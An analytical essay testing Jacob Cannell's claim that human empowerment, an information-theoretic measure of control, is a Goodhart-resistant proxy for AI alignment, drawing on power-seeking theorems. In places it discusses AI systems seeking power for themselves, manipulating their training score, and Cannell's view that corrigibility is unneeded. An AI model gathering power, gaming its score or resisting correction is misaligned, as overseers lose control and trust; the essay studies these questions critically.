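# Empowerment as a proxy objective, and whether it withstands Goodhart's law

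## What are empowerment and Goodhart's law?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much influence an agent's actions could have over its future. It comes from research on artificial life and robotics, where an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Goodhart's law comes from economics and holds that a statistic that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the statistic to guide their decisions.

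Nobody can write down everything a person wants, so an AI system built to help people has to pursue a substitute. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), most prominently Jacob Cannell, have proposed human empowerment. An assistant with this objective would give a person as much influence over the future as it could and let them decide how to use it, so its designers wouldn't need a list of the person's goals. Cannell and others also hold that this objective would largely escape Goodhart's law. Checking that claim requires more precise definitions of empowerment and Goodhart's law.

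### Measuring control in bits

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations, for each task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one function that would work for any creature or machine. An animal cannot learn from a fatal error, and deaths in a small population give evolution little feedback. They therefore conjectured that organisms do better with a local signal that separates good situations from bad ones early. Sugar concentration can be this signal for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person. Each signal works only in its own case, but all three are linked to having more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places to reproduce, a high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things.

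The number of available actions is a poor measure of an agent's options, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if the result it perceives never varies. They turned to information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for noisy communication lines, and treated acting as sending a message. The actions are the signal sent, the world is the line, and what the agent later senses is the signal received. The more the signal received reveals about the actions, the more influence the actions had.

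Mutual information puts a number on this. For an action A and a later sensor reading S it is

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s}p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, p(s | a) is the chance of reading s after that action, and p(s) is the overall chance of that reading. The sum is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the action, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. It also equals the uncertainty about the reading before the action is known minus the uncertainty left afterward, which is easier to compute by hand.

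Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to behave. Channel capacity removes that dependence, since it is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(a) could produce. Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows it:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\,S_{t+n}),\qquad A_t^n=(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1})$$

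Suppose a person has a panel of four buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp. If they press the buttons equally often, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about which lamp will light, and none after learning which button was pressed. No other pattern of pressing makes this reduction in uncertainty larger, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the general rule that when every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reachable outcomes. Doubling that number adds one bit, whether it goes from one to two or from a thousand to two thousand.

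If the panel is rewired so that every button lights one of the four lamps at random, with the same odds, the lamp gives no information about which button was pressed. The fraction inside the logarithm is then always 1, so empowerment is 0.

Partial reliability is worth less than one might guess. Suppose there are two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights the wrong lamp a quarter of the time. With equal pressing the uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit. Once the button is known, the uncertainty is still −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼, about 0.81 bits. The difference is about 0.19 bits, so buttons that work three times in four carry less than a fifth of the empowerment of buttons that always work. (Equal pressing is the best pattern here by symmetry. For lopsided cases researchers find the maximum with a standard iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.)

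Empowerment is defined by the influence a person's actions could have, whether or not the person uses it. Someone who only ever presses the first of the four reliable buttons produces no mutual information but still has 2 bits of empowerment. Effective empowerment, the influence that actions have under a person's actual behaviour, may be far below the maximum.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks, and on what its sensor registers. Klyubin and colleagues computed both effects for an agent that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions on an unbounded grid. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some cells and lowers the figure slightly, to no less than 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as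 7.79 bits, because the agent can then bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. That gain appears only if the sensor registers the box, since empowerment includes only effects that the agent can sense. If the agent senses only its own position, the figure with a pushable box is 5.93 bits everywhere.

Empowerment is defined without reference to a goal. Salge and colleagues list this independence from any task as one of its advantages, along with an agent's ability to compute it from local knowledge. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) contrasts empowerment with goal attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. The panel gives 2 bits of empowerment whether its four lamps stand for the four things a person most wants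 or for four shades of grey paint.

The 2005 formula also fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so the person cannrespond to what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which every action may depend on what has happened so far, and they measure influence over the whole course of events instead of its endpoint. This version never gives a lower value than the original. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent which computes empowerment from its own model of the world gets an approximation, which a poor model will skew. An assistant that maximises human empowerment will therefore, in practice, maximise an estimate of it.

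### The agent's own empowerment and a person's

Maximising empowerment means moving towards situations that score high on it, not carrying out the actions that appear in the formula. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent near a cliff. The agent may score higher at the edge, because jumping is one more thing it could do there, but it will not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom.

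For most of the field's history, agents maximised their own empowerment. Their behaviour looks like self-preservation. Simulated agents balance poles and steady bicycles without being rewarded for it, and robots avoid tight corners. Death is the worst outcome because all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. A capable AI system with this objective would gather influence for itself, which is nearly the opposite of the alignment proposal's aim.

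Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should also choose its actions to raise the empowerment of a human nearby. They offered this as a rough, computable stand-in for Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way. The beam cannot hurt the robot, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person pass. It is low when the robot crowds the person and gets in the way. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore walk into the beam and otherwise keep some distance, without being programmed with rules about lasers or personal space. Salge and Polani trace the core of the idea to a 2014 workshop paper they wrote with Cornelius Glackin. They also build on a 2016 paper in which Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton used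 related measures to control a companion character in a dungeon game.

Salge and Polani's method requires the robot to have a model of what the human can do and perceive, and the choice of human sensors determines which kinds of influence the robot will protect. The horizon is a more serious limit. Laws, such as environmental laws, often restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would count such a restriction purely as a loss. Salge and Polani therefore thought the method best suited to short-term interactions and did not present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also conjectured that, with a long enough horizon, a robot maximising human empowerment would look after itself, because it could not protect anyone if it were broken.

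*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent egoistic if it maximises its own empowerment and altruistic if it maximises another agent's. An altruistic agent in this sense acts to give the other agent more influence over its own future, not to gain influence over that agent.

### Proxies, and how they fail

The true objective is what a person or designer wants, whether or not anyone can state it. A proxy is the measurable quantity that a system optimises in its place. Empowerment was a proxy from the beginning. Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people say yes without imagining their lives with and without one, and Salge and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge by something simpler, such as how prepared they would be. Empowerment is a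 proxy for preparedness, which is a proxy for an organism's prospects of survival and reproduction. They also mention that the substitution fails when the state somebody wants is not a highly empowered one, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek it out. The alignment proposal uses a person's empowerment as a proxy for whatever that person wants.

Optimisation strength is how thoroughly a system searches for high proxy scores. More training, longer planning and greater capability all increase it. For example, picking the highest-scoring plan out of three billion is stronger optimisation than picking it out of three.

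The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control events. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." These slogans cover several different failures, of which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so allows only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way of optimising harder.

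**Regressional** Goodhart occurs when the metric is the goal plus some noise, so a search for high scores selects for both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidates' playing will usually be less exceptional than their height. If goal and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point on the metric brings only half a point of the goal on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the metric is can discount high scores in advance. These judgements are compatible because discounting corrects the forecast but doesn't remove the gap between metric and goal.

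**Extremal.** A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may break down in extreme ones, and a hard search tends to reach extremes. Two painkillers relieve a headache better than one, but thirty would put someone in hospital. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The relationship may always have been more complicated than a narrow range of observations could reveal. Or the world itself may change past some point, as when wind exceeds what a gauge was designed for and the readings come out too low. This form is harder to predict than the regressional one because there may be no sign of the break in the familiar range.

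**Causal.** A metric can be correlated with a goal without causing it, in which case raising the metric does nothing for the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the metric without teaching students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, describes a subtler case. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long. If the learned score rewards length, selecting for that score produces longer answers that are no more informative.

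**Adversarial** Goodhart occurs when somebody else responds to the metric with aims of their own. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward and left the country with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story but doubt that it happened. The same thing can occur in training if an AI system starts to manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its 2022 models as too weak for that and cautions that its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

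A single case can involve several of these at once, and some do more damage than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the metric is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and ask what happens to G as one selects a smaller and smaller top fraction of options ranked by M. The result depends on how often ξ takes very large values. When goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, M loses its value only very slowly. With a bounded goal and an exponentially distributed discrepancy, G rises for a while and then levels off. But if large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), M and G become negatively correlated among the top options,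 and selecting harder lowers G.

### What immunity would mean

To test the claim about empowerment, we can call a proxy immune to Goodhart's law if optimising it harder never lowers the expected value of the true objective. Let G(k) be that expected value when a system optimises the proxy with strength k. The proxy is immune if G(k′) is at least G(k) whenever k′ is greater than k. This standard is lenient in that it lets G level off, so a proxy with only weak Goodhart effects or bell-curve noise passes. It is also strict, because it covers every strength, including those that no existing system has reached.

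The claim that empowerment is immune to Goodhart's law is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. One is that empowerment is a useful proxy, meaning that an assistant that pursues it to some degree leaves people better off than no assistant would. The other is that it is the best proxy available. Neither implies immunity. Suppose that an assistant pursuing human empowerment at three rising levels of strength gives a person 5, 8 and 3 units of what they want, and that the best rival proxy gives 2, 4 and 1. Empowerment is useful and beats the rival at every level, but it is not immune, because the person gets 5 fewer units at the top level than at the middle one. A proxy that gave 1 unit at every level would be immune but of little use.

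A proxy can do harm even when it correlates highly with the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed cases, a metric that correlates with the goal at 0.9 over all options may do harm when used to select less than about the top half. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is roughly the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures assume that the discrepancy between the metric and the goal is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct an example without this independence, in which harder optimisation drives the goal down without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal.

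The three claims also call for different evidence. Trials with people or simulated people can show that an empowering assistant is useful, and comparisons with other objectives can show that empowerment is the best one available. Trials cannot establish immunity to Goodhart's law, because they cover only the optimization strengths that were tested. A single environment in which a person's empowerment rises but they end up with less of what they want would refute an unrestricted claim of immunity. A theorem could establish immunity for the worlds and people that satisfy its assumptions.

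## Why would empowerment resist Goodhart's law?

A proxy would be safe to optimise if pursuing it hard led to the same actions as pursuing the true objective. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that human empowerment comes close to meeting this condition over the long run. People have very different final goals, but nearly everyone needs to stay alive and have health, knowledge, money and influence to achieve them.

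Cannell runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI safety on the forum LessWrong in his free time, according to *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), a review of his views. He made his case in his post, in replies to readers beneath it, and in other threads. He called empowerment about as immune to Goodhart's law as an objective can be in one of those threads.

Cannell sees evolution as a precedent. About 10¹¹ ticks of the brain's fastest rhythms (100 a second for 32 years) pass between a person's birth and reproduction, and no brain could plan over so many steps. Natural selection instead produced creatures that seek influence over their surroundings, which eventually helps them reproduce. Cannell traces curiosity, the wish for status and much of what people find fun to this drive, and treats sex as the main exception. But he also remarks that an empowering AI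 might shrink the biological population, and that rich, educated societies are already heading that way. If reproduction was the true objective and empowerment the proxy, this trend is a Goodhart effect, because people have gained power while reproducing less.

### The argument in order

A trajectory is one possible course of events from now into the distant future. A planner ranks trajectories by some objective and acts to bring about one that ranks highly. Cannell's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

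1. A Goodhart effect is a gap between the trajectory a planner picks for a proxy and the one it would pick for the true objective, and the gap widens as optimisation gets stronger.
2. As planners look further ahead, the best trajectories for nearly all reasonable goals become the same.
3. Empowerment gives its highest scores to these shared trajectories.
4. Therefore an assistant that optimises a person's empowerment, with enough foresight, comes close to optimising whatever goal the person has.

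Premise 1 measures failure by how much two trajectories differ, but people care about how much worse off they are. Two routes to an airport may differ at every turn and be equally good. Arriving a minute before the gate closes is almost the same trajectory as arriving a minute after, but the person who arrives after misses the flight. The premise is therefore reliable only where small differences in trajectory do the person little harm.

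Premise 2 is a version of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals seek the same means. Cannell credits it to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and finds the same principle in the work of Klyubin and colleagues. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a woman of twenty will eventually want to found a hospital or sail around the world. Good health, savings and friends would help her do either, so for years the assistant can help her in the same way. That changes when she starts using these resources for one goal, so the premise depends on how much of a person's life comes before that point. Cannell told one critic that the best path is generally different for each starting point, so the convergence is among the goals that one person in one situation might have, not among different people.

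He also says that experiments show the convergence to be fast compared with a human lifetime. Agents that maximise rough estimates of their own empowerment have learned to use keys, block lava and escape predators in small simulated worlds. This is evidence that empowerment is useful over short horizons, but testing premise 2 would mean comparing the best plans for many different goals to see whether they merge. Cannell also describes a prototype by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues that is closer to the alignment proposal. In it, an assistant helps a second agent in a grid world without knowing what earns that agent a reward. With a short horizon, the assistant stops the agent from entering a tunnel, where it would have few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant lets it through to reach a large reward at the far end. In this maze, at least, looking further ahead brought the assistant's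 behaviour closer to what the other agent wanted.

For premise 3, Cannell changes the original definition of empowerment, which is influence over what a person later senses. Under that definition, a mirror raises empowerment because it gives every movement a visible effect. This is a small Goodhart effect, so the immunity claim applies at most to a corrected version of the measure. Cannell prefers to measure influence over future states of the world, and a mirror hardly changes that influence.

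In the thread with the immunity claim, Cannell describes empowerment as the objective whose trajectories lie closest to those of all reasonable goals, and concludes that it is by definition the best possible proxy. But the closest proxy may still be far from those goals. Immunity depends on his further claim that the gap closes as optimisation gets stronger, and on the person never becoming worse off while it closes. A proxy that did harm under moderate optimisation but recovered under stronger optimisation would satisfy the conclusion in step 4 without being immune.

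Cannell gives one answer to all four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. It fits the extremal form best, since he expects the link between power and success to strengthen under hard optimisation, where other proxies break down. It also fits the causal form, because power helps to bring about what a person wants and does not merely accompany it. Regressional noise should matter less if the plans for different goals really converge. The adversarial form is harder to cover this way, because Premise 2 describes the assistant's own plans and leaves out what other people might do once they learn how the assistant measures empowerment.

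### The limit formula

One reader feared that an empowering AI might keep people alive in some mutilated form. Cannell replied with a formula:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}P(w_t)\right)\;\approx\; f\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}V(w_t)\right)$$

Here w_t is the state of the world at step t. V(w_t) is how much the person values that state, which nobody needs to know, and P(w_t) is how much power the person has in it. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1, so multiplying by βᵗ gives later steps less weight. The planning function f takes an objective and returns the trajectory a planner would choose for it. Cannell writes the limit only on the left, but β appears on both sides, so the person must also discount the future very little. As β approaches 1, planning for power and planning for the person's real values lead to roughly the same plan.

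A person's patience can determine whether they should invest in long-term power. Suppose they can spend their savings on a holiday worth 20 units to them now, or on training that will bring them 1 unit at every step from step 10 onward. With a discount factor of β, the training is worth β¹⁰/(1 − β) in total. That is about 3.5 units when β is 0.9 and about 90 when β is 0.99, so the less patient person should take the holiday and the more patient one should train. The result is the same whether the units come from music or mountaineering. An assistant that maximises only the person's long-term power would favour the training in both cases, which is the right choice only for the patient person.

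The formula is a sketch, not a theorem. Cannell relies on existing convergence theorems for his claim that a suitable P exists, but it is disputed whether theorems about power-seeking show this. He does not derive that P is a channel capacity, though he calls it empowerment in a later reply. He also gives no bound on the error in the approximation (≈). He says the result holds for a wide class of values and for discount factors that seem to include or overlap those of humans.

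The limit also concerns patience, whereas Goodhart's law concerns optimisation strength. An assistant that compares a billion plans instead of a thousand, with β still at 0.9, optimises harder without getting any closer to the limit. Cannell connects the two in a reply to another reader. He thinks that discounting comes from uncertainty about the future, so agents that predict and steer the future better will naturally become more patient. This may be true of some agents, but it is an extra assumption, because a designer can set a capable system's discount factor to any value. For the limit to apply, the person would also have to become more patient.

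In a second version of the formula, the planner draws a trajectory at random instead of picking the best one, with odds proportional to the trajectory's probability multiplied by its score. A trajectory with a score of 1,000 and a probability of one in a million gets a weight of 0.001, while one with a score of 10 and a probability of one in ten gets a weight of 1. Cannell says this kind of planner avoids the problems of adversarial optimisation, in which a search finds freak trajectories that exploit errors in the objective. If so, some of the protection comes from the planner rather than from empowerment, and designers could get it with any other proxy.

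### When nobody knows what people will want

Cannell also argues from uncertainty about people's values, which are complicated and change over time. An assistant with a detailed model of them would get some details wrong, and the errors would compound as it planned further ahead. If it fully accounted for this uncertainty, he argues, it would arrive at a maximum-entropy distribution over the person's future values, the set of probabilities that assumes the least. For example, if the assistant knows only that a person will want one of four things, this distribution gives each a probability of one in four. He claims that for a wide class of values, optimising empowerment is equivalent to optimising for such a distribution, though elsewhere in the same discussion he says only that the two seem equivalent or similar.

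The panel of buttons and lamps shows why this is plausible. Suppose a person will want one of four lamps lit tomorrow, each equally likely, and the assistant installs the buttons today. If it installs buttons for two of the lamps, the person has 1 bit of empowerment and a 50% chance of being able to light the lamp they want. If it installs buttons for all four, the person has 2 bits and is certain to be able to light it.

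The match depends on the person being equally likely to want each lamp. Suppose they will want the first with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with equal probability. Buttons for the first two lamps then give 1 bit and satisfy the person about 93 per cent of the time, while buttons for the last three give about 1.58 bits and satisfy them 10 per cent of the time. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the three buttons. Equal odds reflect near-total ignorance, which is a more reasonable assumption about what people will value in a thousand years than about what they would like for dinner, and Cannell is mainly interested in the distant future.

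This argument requires only that wider options help on average across the possible goals, whereas the limit formula requires different goals to share one best trajectory. The argument could therefore still hold if premise 2 failed. But its conclusion is weaker, because a policy that is best on average over everything a person might want can still be bad for someone who wants one particular thing.

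### Happiness, share prices and power

In the thread with the immunity claim, Cannell imagines three AI systems that become very capable. One maximises a crude measure of human happiness, another a company's stock value, and the third human empowerment. He expects all three to start by gathering power for themselves, because power helps with each aim. In his account, the happiness maximiser then tiles the universe with smiling faces, a scenario he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, or more realistically re-engineers people to be docile, stupid and blissful. The stock-value maximiser causes hyperinflation, because a share fetches more dollars when each dollar is worth less. The empowerment maximiser uses its power to keep people alive and widen their options.

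Happiness measures and share prices can both rise in ways that leave people worse off, and a strong optimiser will find those ways. Cannell argues that empowerment can't, because whatever ruins a person's ability to pursue their goals also lowers their empowerment. His comparison cannot establish this, because it considers the worst ways to raise happiness measures and share prices but only the intended way to raise empowerment. Readers of the post looked for bad ways to raise empowerment, and one proposed a machine that encrypts a person's actions and lets the result determine the fate of the universe.

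If all capable systems start by gathering power, nobody can tell from their early behaviour which ones will help people. Cannell accepts this and calls it probably bad news for alignment. He suggests inspecting a system's internal workings and testing it in a simulated world, where its later behaviour might show sooner. The more completely systems converge, as premise 2 says they do, the longer helpful and selfish ones would look the same. Cannell also argues that if human empowerment is a sufficient objective, corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it) is not useful. Without corrigibility, a design would depend heavily on the objective being right.

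### What Cannell concedes

The post's title includes "almost" because empowerment matches only the long-term part of what people want. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up a little power for some pleasure, and Cannell agrees that an AI optimising purely for their empowerment would always choose the long-term gain. Premise 2 therefore holds only for a person's long-term values. Cannell proposes that the assistant learn people's short-term preferences, which he thinks are much easier to model, and use empowerment for everything else. The learned part would be an ordinary proxy with no special resistance to Goodhart's law, and designers would have to decide where the long term begins. He also considers giving the assistant a discount factor that matches the person's, but warns that doing too much of this brings back the divergence between empowerment and values.

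Practical systems will also have to approximate empowerment, because nobody can compute channel capacity over long horizons. Cannell included this caveat in his immunity claim, adding that whether an approximation is open to Goodhart effects depends on many details. The need to approximate weakens premise 3, since a poor estimate may score the wrong trajectories highest. Even an exact calculation can mislead. Cannell points out that anyone could in principle type a fairly short string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula counts that wealth as within reach, although nobody could work out the string. He thinks a good measure would have to account for what a person can realistically compute.

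He argues that an AI seeking power for itself would need good estimates too, so any powerful system will have solved the problem. He expects such a system to model other agents by adapting its model of itself. But a system that misjudges its own power finds out when its plans fail, whereas it may get much weaker feedback about someone else's power.

Premise 3 also requires the assistant to keep track of who the person is. In the formula, P has to refer to the same person as V at every future step, which Cannell calls much of the challenge. When responding to the fear of mutilated survivors, he said that such an outcome would be a failure to recognise the person's future self, not a failure of empowerment as an objective, but the person would be just as badly off either way. He sees identity as a practical problem because he expects people to move their minds into computers eventually, and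 he acknowledges that people disagree about whether someone would survive the move.

Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for a person who wants to die, which is an exception to premise 2. He argues that an ideally aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, so he counts the case in empowerment's favour. Another reader replied that several countries permit euthanasia. The exception also makes it less clear what "reasonable" means in the premise. If a reasonable goal is just one that power serves, premise 2 is true by definition, and someone still has to show that real people's goals are reasonable in this sense.

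Premise 2 covers even fewer cases because people care about one another. The post claims convergence for egocentric utility functions, but a parent may want to give up power so that a child can have it. Cannell agrees that naively maximising one person's empowerment could be "a tragic failure". He would rather have an AI empower humanity as a whole, or agents in general, but he leaves open how it should combine different people's empowerment into a single score.

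## Do agents with different goals really take the same path?

Premise 2 of Cannell's argument is that planners with different goals will find the same best trajectory if they look far enough ahead. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he calls this trajectory a "golden path" and holds that empowerment estimates it directly. When a reader objected, he replied that a person's best long-term path diverges from the empowering one only when the planning horizon is short or the discounting is heavy. We can check this claim in worlds small enough to list every plan.

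The best-known convergence theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which is about AI systems that might take power from people while pursuing their own goals. Cannell needs the same kind of result so that an assistant can help a person whose goal it doesn't know.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, sometimes at random. A reward function assigns each state a number for how desirable that state is to the agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total reward, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor β.

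They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging the best that an agent could do from a state over many reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\beta)=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\beta)-R(s)\big]$$

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V*(s, β) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total grows without limit as β approaches 1.

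Suppose the reward of each state is independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), which follows from the fact that the chance of all n falling below x is xⁿ. A very patient agent therefore has a POWER of 1/2 in a state it can never leave, 2/3 if it can choose between two such states, and 3/4 if it can choose among three.

Empowerment in these three cases is 0, 1 and about 1.58 bits. Both measures rank the cases in the same order, but extra options affect them differently. Each doubling of the options adds one bit of empowerment. Going from one option to two raises POWER by 0.167, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only 0.005, because the best of 100 independent options is already close to the best possible.

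Empowerment and POWER can also disagree about which state is better. Suppose a person takes one of two jobs and later lives in one of two towns. In one world each job leads to a particular town, and in another the person can combine either job with either town. In both worlds, empowerment is 1 bit whether it is measured over the state one step ahead or two steps ahead. But only the second world lets a person who wants the first job and the second town have both, and its POWER is higher. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure and suggest that measuring influence over whole trajectories might fix the problem, as the version of empowerment used by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues does. In another of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. This makes empowerment hard to use in an argument about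 what happens as planners look further ahead.

### What "most reward functions" means

No action is best for every goal. For any state, there is a reward function that makes it the best place to be. If the only goal under consideration is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER.

Turner and colleagues therefore count goals. They start with a reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its values among the states. Going right is at least as good as going left for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many reshufflings favour right as favour left.

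The proof uses symmetry. Suppose that going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, and at least one more. If a reward function favours left, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right produces a reward function that favours right. Each reshuffling of the rewards that favours left is paired in this way with a different one that favours right, so those favouring left can never be a majority.

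This result holds at every discount factor, but it requires a degree of symmetry that few environments have. It is also weaker than the word "most" suggests, because a tie satisfies the definition. And it weights every reshuffling equally, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice.

Turner and colleagues can relax the symmetry requirement if the agent is perfectly patient. Such an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, which depends only on the state where it settles or the cycle it repeats forever. They prove that if one set of these endings contains a copy of another set, most reward functions favour an ending in the larger set.

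In the video game Pac-Man, for example, ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while a player who stays alive can settle into thousands of different patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including many unrelated to the game's score.

A corollary of the same theorem is less helpful to Cannell. When an agent could settle in any of several states, most reward functions do not have it settle in any particular one. Cannell mentions that agents driven only by empowerment move to the centres of rooms and mazes. The middle of a room is a good place to start from, and many goals might have a robot pass through it, but most would not keep it there.

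### The hub

Suppose an agent is at a fork that it can't return to after leaving. If it goes left, it reaches a permanent state, which it can never leave. If it goes right, it reaches a hub, where it can stay indefinitely or move on to one of three other permanent states. A school-leaver might face a choice like this between taking over the family farm for good and going to university, where they could stay on or leave for one of three professions.

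The agent can rest in five places: the left state, the hub and the three exits. Let their rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let β be so close to 1 that only the final resting place matters.

Each of the five is equally likely to have the highest reward. Four of them are on the right, so going right is optimal for four fifths of reward functions. Agents with different goals do converge here, partly because they value later rewards. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the left state with the hub and go right for only half of reward functions.

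The agreement ends at the hub, which is the best place to stay for only one fifth of reward functions. An agent there can bring about four different outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits at every horizon, compared with 0 bits in any permanent state. A pure empowerment maximiser therefore stays at the hub forever, whatever the rewards are. An agent that maximised POWER for its own sake would stay too, because the hub has a POWER of 4/5 and each permanent state has 1/2. The theorems describe agents that gain power as a means to another goal, and these agents usually leave the hub.

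An agent that knows its goal gets the best of five rewards, which averages 5/6. An agent that stays at the hub gets the hub's reward, which averages 1/2. It would get the same average by going left without knowing the rewards, even though its empowerment is 2 bits at the hub and zero on the left.

Now suppose an assistant brings a person to the hub and the person then chooses. They get the best of four rewards, which averages 4/5. They lose something only when the left state was best, which happens one time in five. They then have to take their second choice, which is worth 1/6 less on average, so the average loss across all cases is 1/30.

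A defender of premise 2 could object that three exits are too few to represent a human life. More exits strengthen the agreement on the first move, but they also make the hub a rarer final choice:

| | 3 exits | 98 exits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions that favour going right | 80% | 99% |
| Reward functions that favour staying at the hub | 20% | 1% |
| Average reward at the true optimum | 0.83 | 0.99 |
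| Average reward from staying at the hub | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average reward if the person chooses at the hub | 0.80 | 0.99 |

We could also put a thousand shared steps before the hub, so agents with different goals would do the same things for a long time. A perfectly patient agent would give those steps no weight, because its average reward depends only on where it ends up.

The more patient an agent is, the more it loses by staying at the hub instead of taking the best exit. If an exit is worth 0.5 more per step than the hub, the discounted gain from moving there is 0.5β/(1 − β), which is 4.5 when β is 0.9 and 49.5 when β is 0.99. Cannell's limit formula, in which planning for power approaches planning for a person's values as β approaches 1, therefore fails here if "power" means empowerment. The divergence remains with an unlimited horizon and almost no discounting, so it can't be due to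 either of the causes he gives.

Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as an earlier study of convergence. This branch of economics studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Drivers heading for different towns may share a turnpike, or toll road, for most of the way, but they still have to leave at different exits.

Agents with different goals sometimes differ even in their first move towards power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to 2/3, but north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. These numbers arise, for example, if north leads to a resting place with a longer road to two others, and north-east leads directly to those two. Going north keeps all three options open, but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the other two. A very patient agent loses little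 by taking the detour, so this is a smaller problem for Cannell than the hub.

### What counting goals leaves out

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems give little support to the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Cannell says that if instrumental convergence fails, that would be good news for alignment in its own way, presumably because AI systems would have less reason to seize power. But Cannell would also lose his reason for expecting human empowerment to serve every goal. Several of Thorstad's objections also apply to Cannell's use of convergence to support that expectation.

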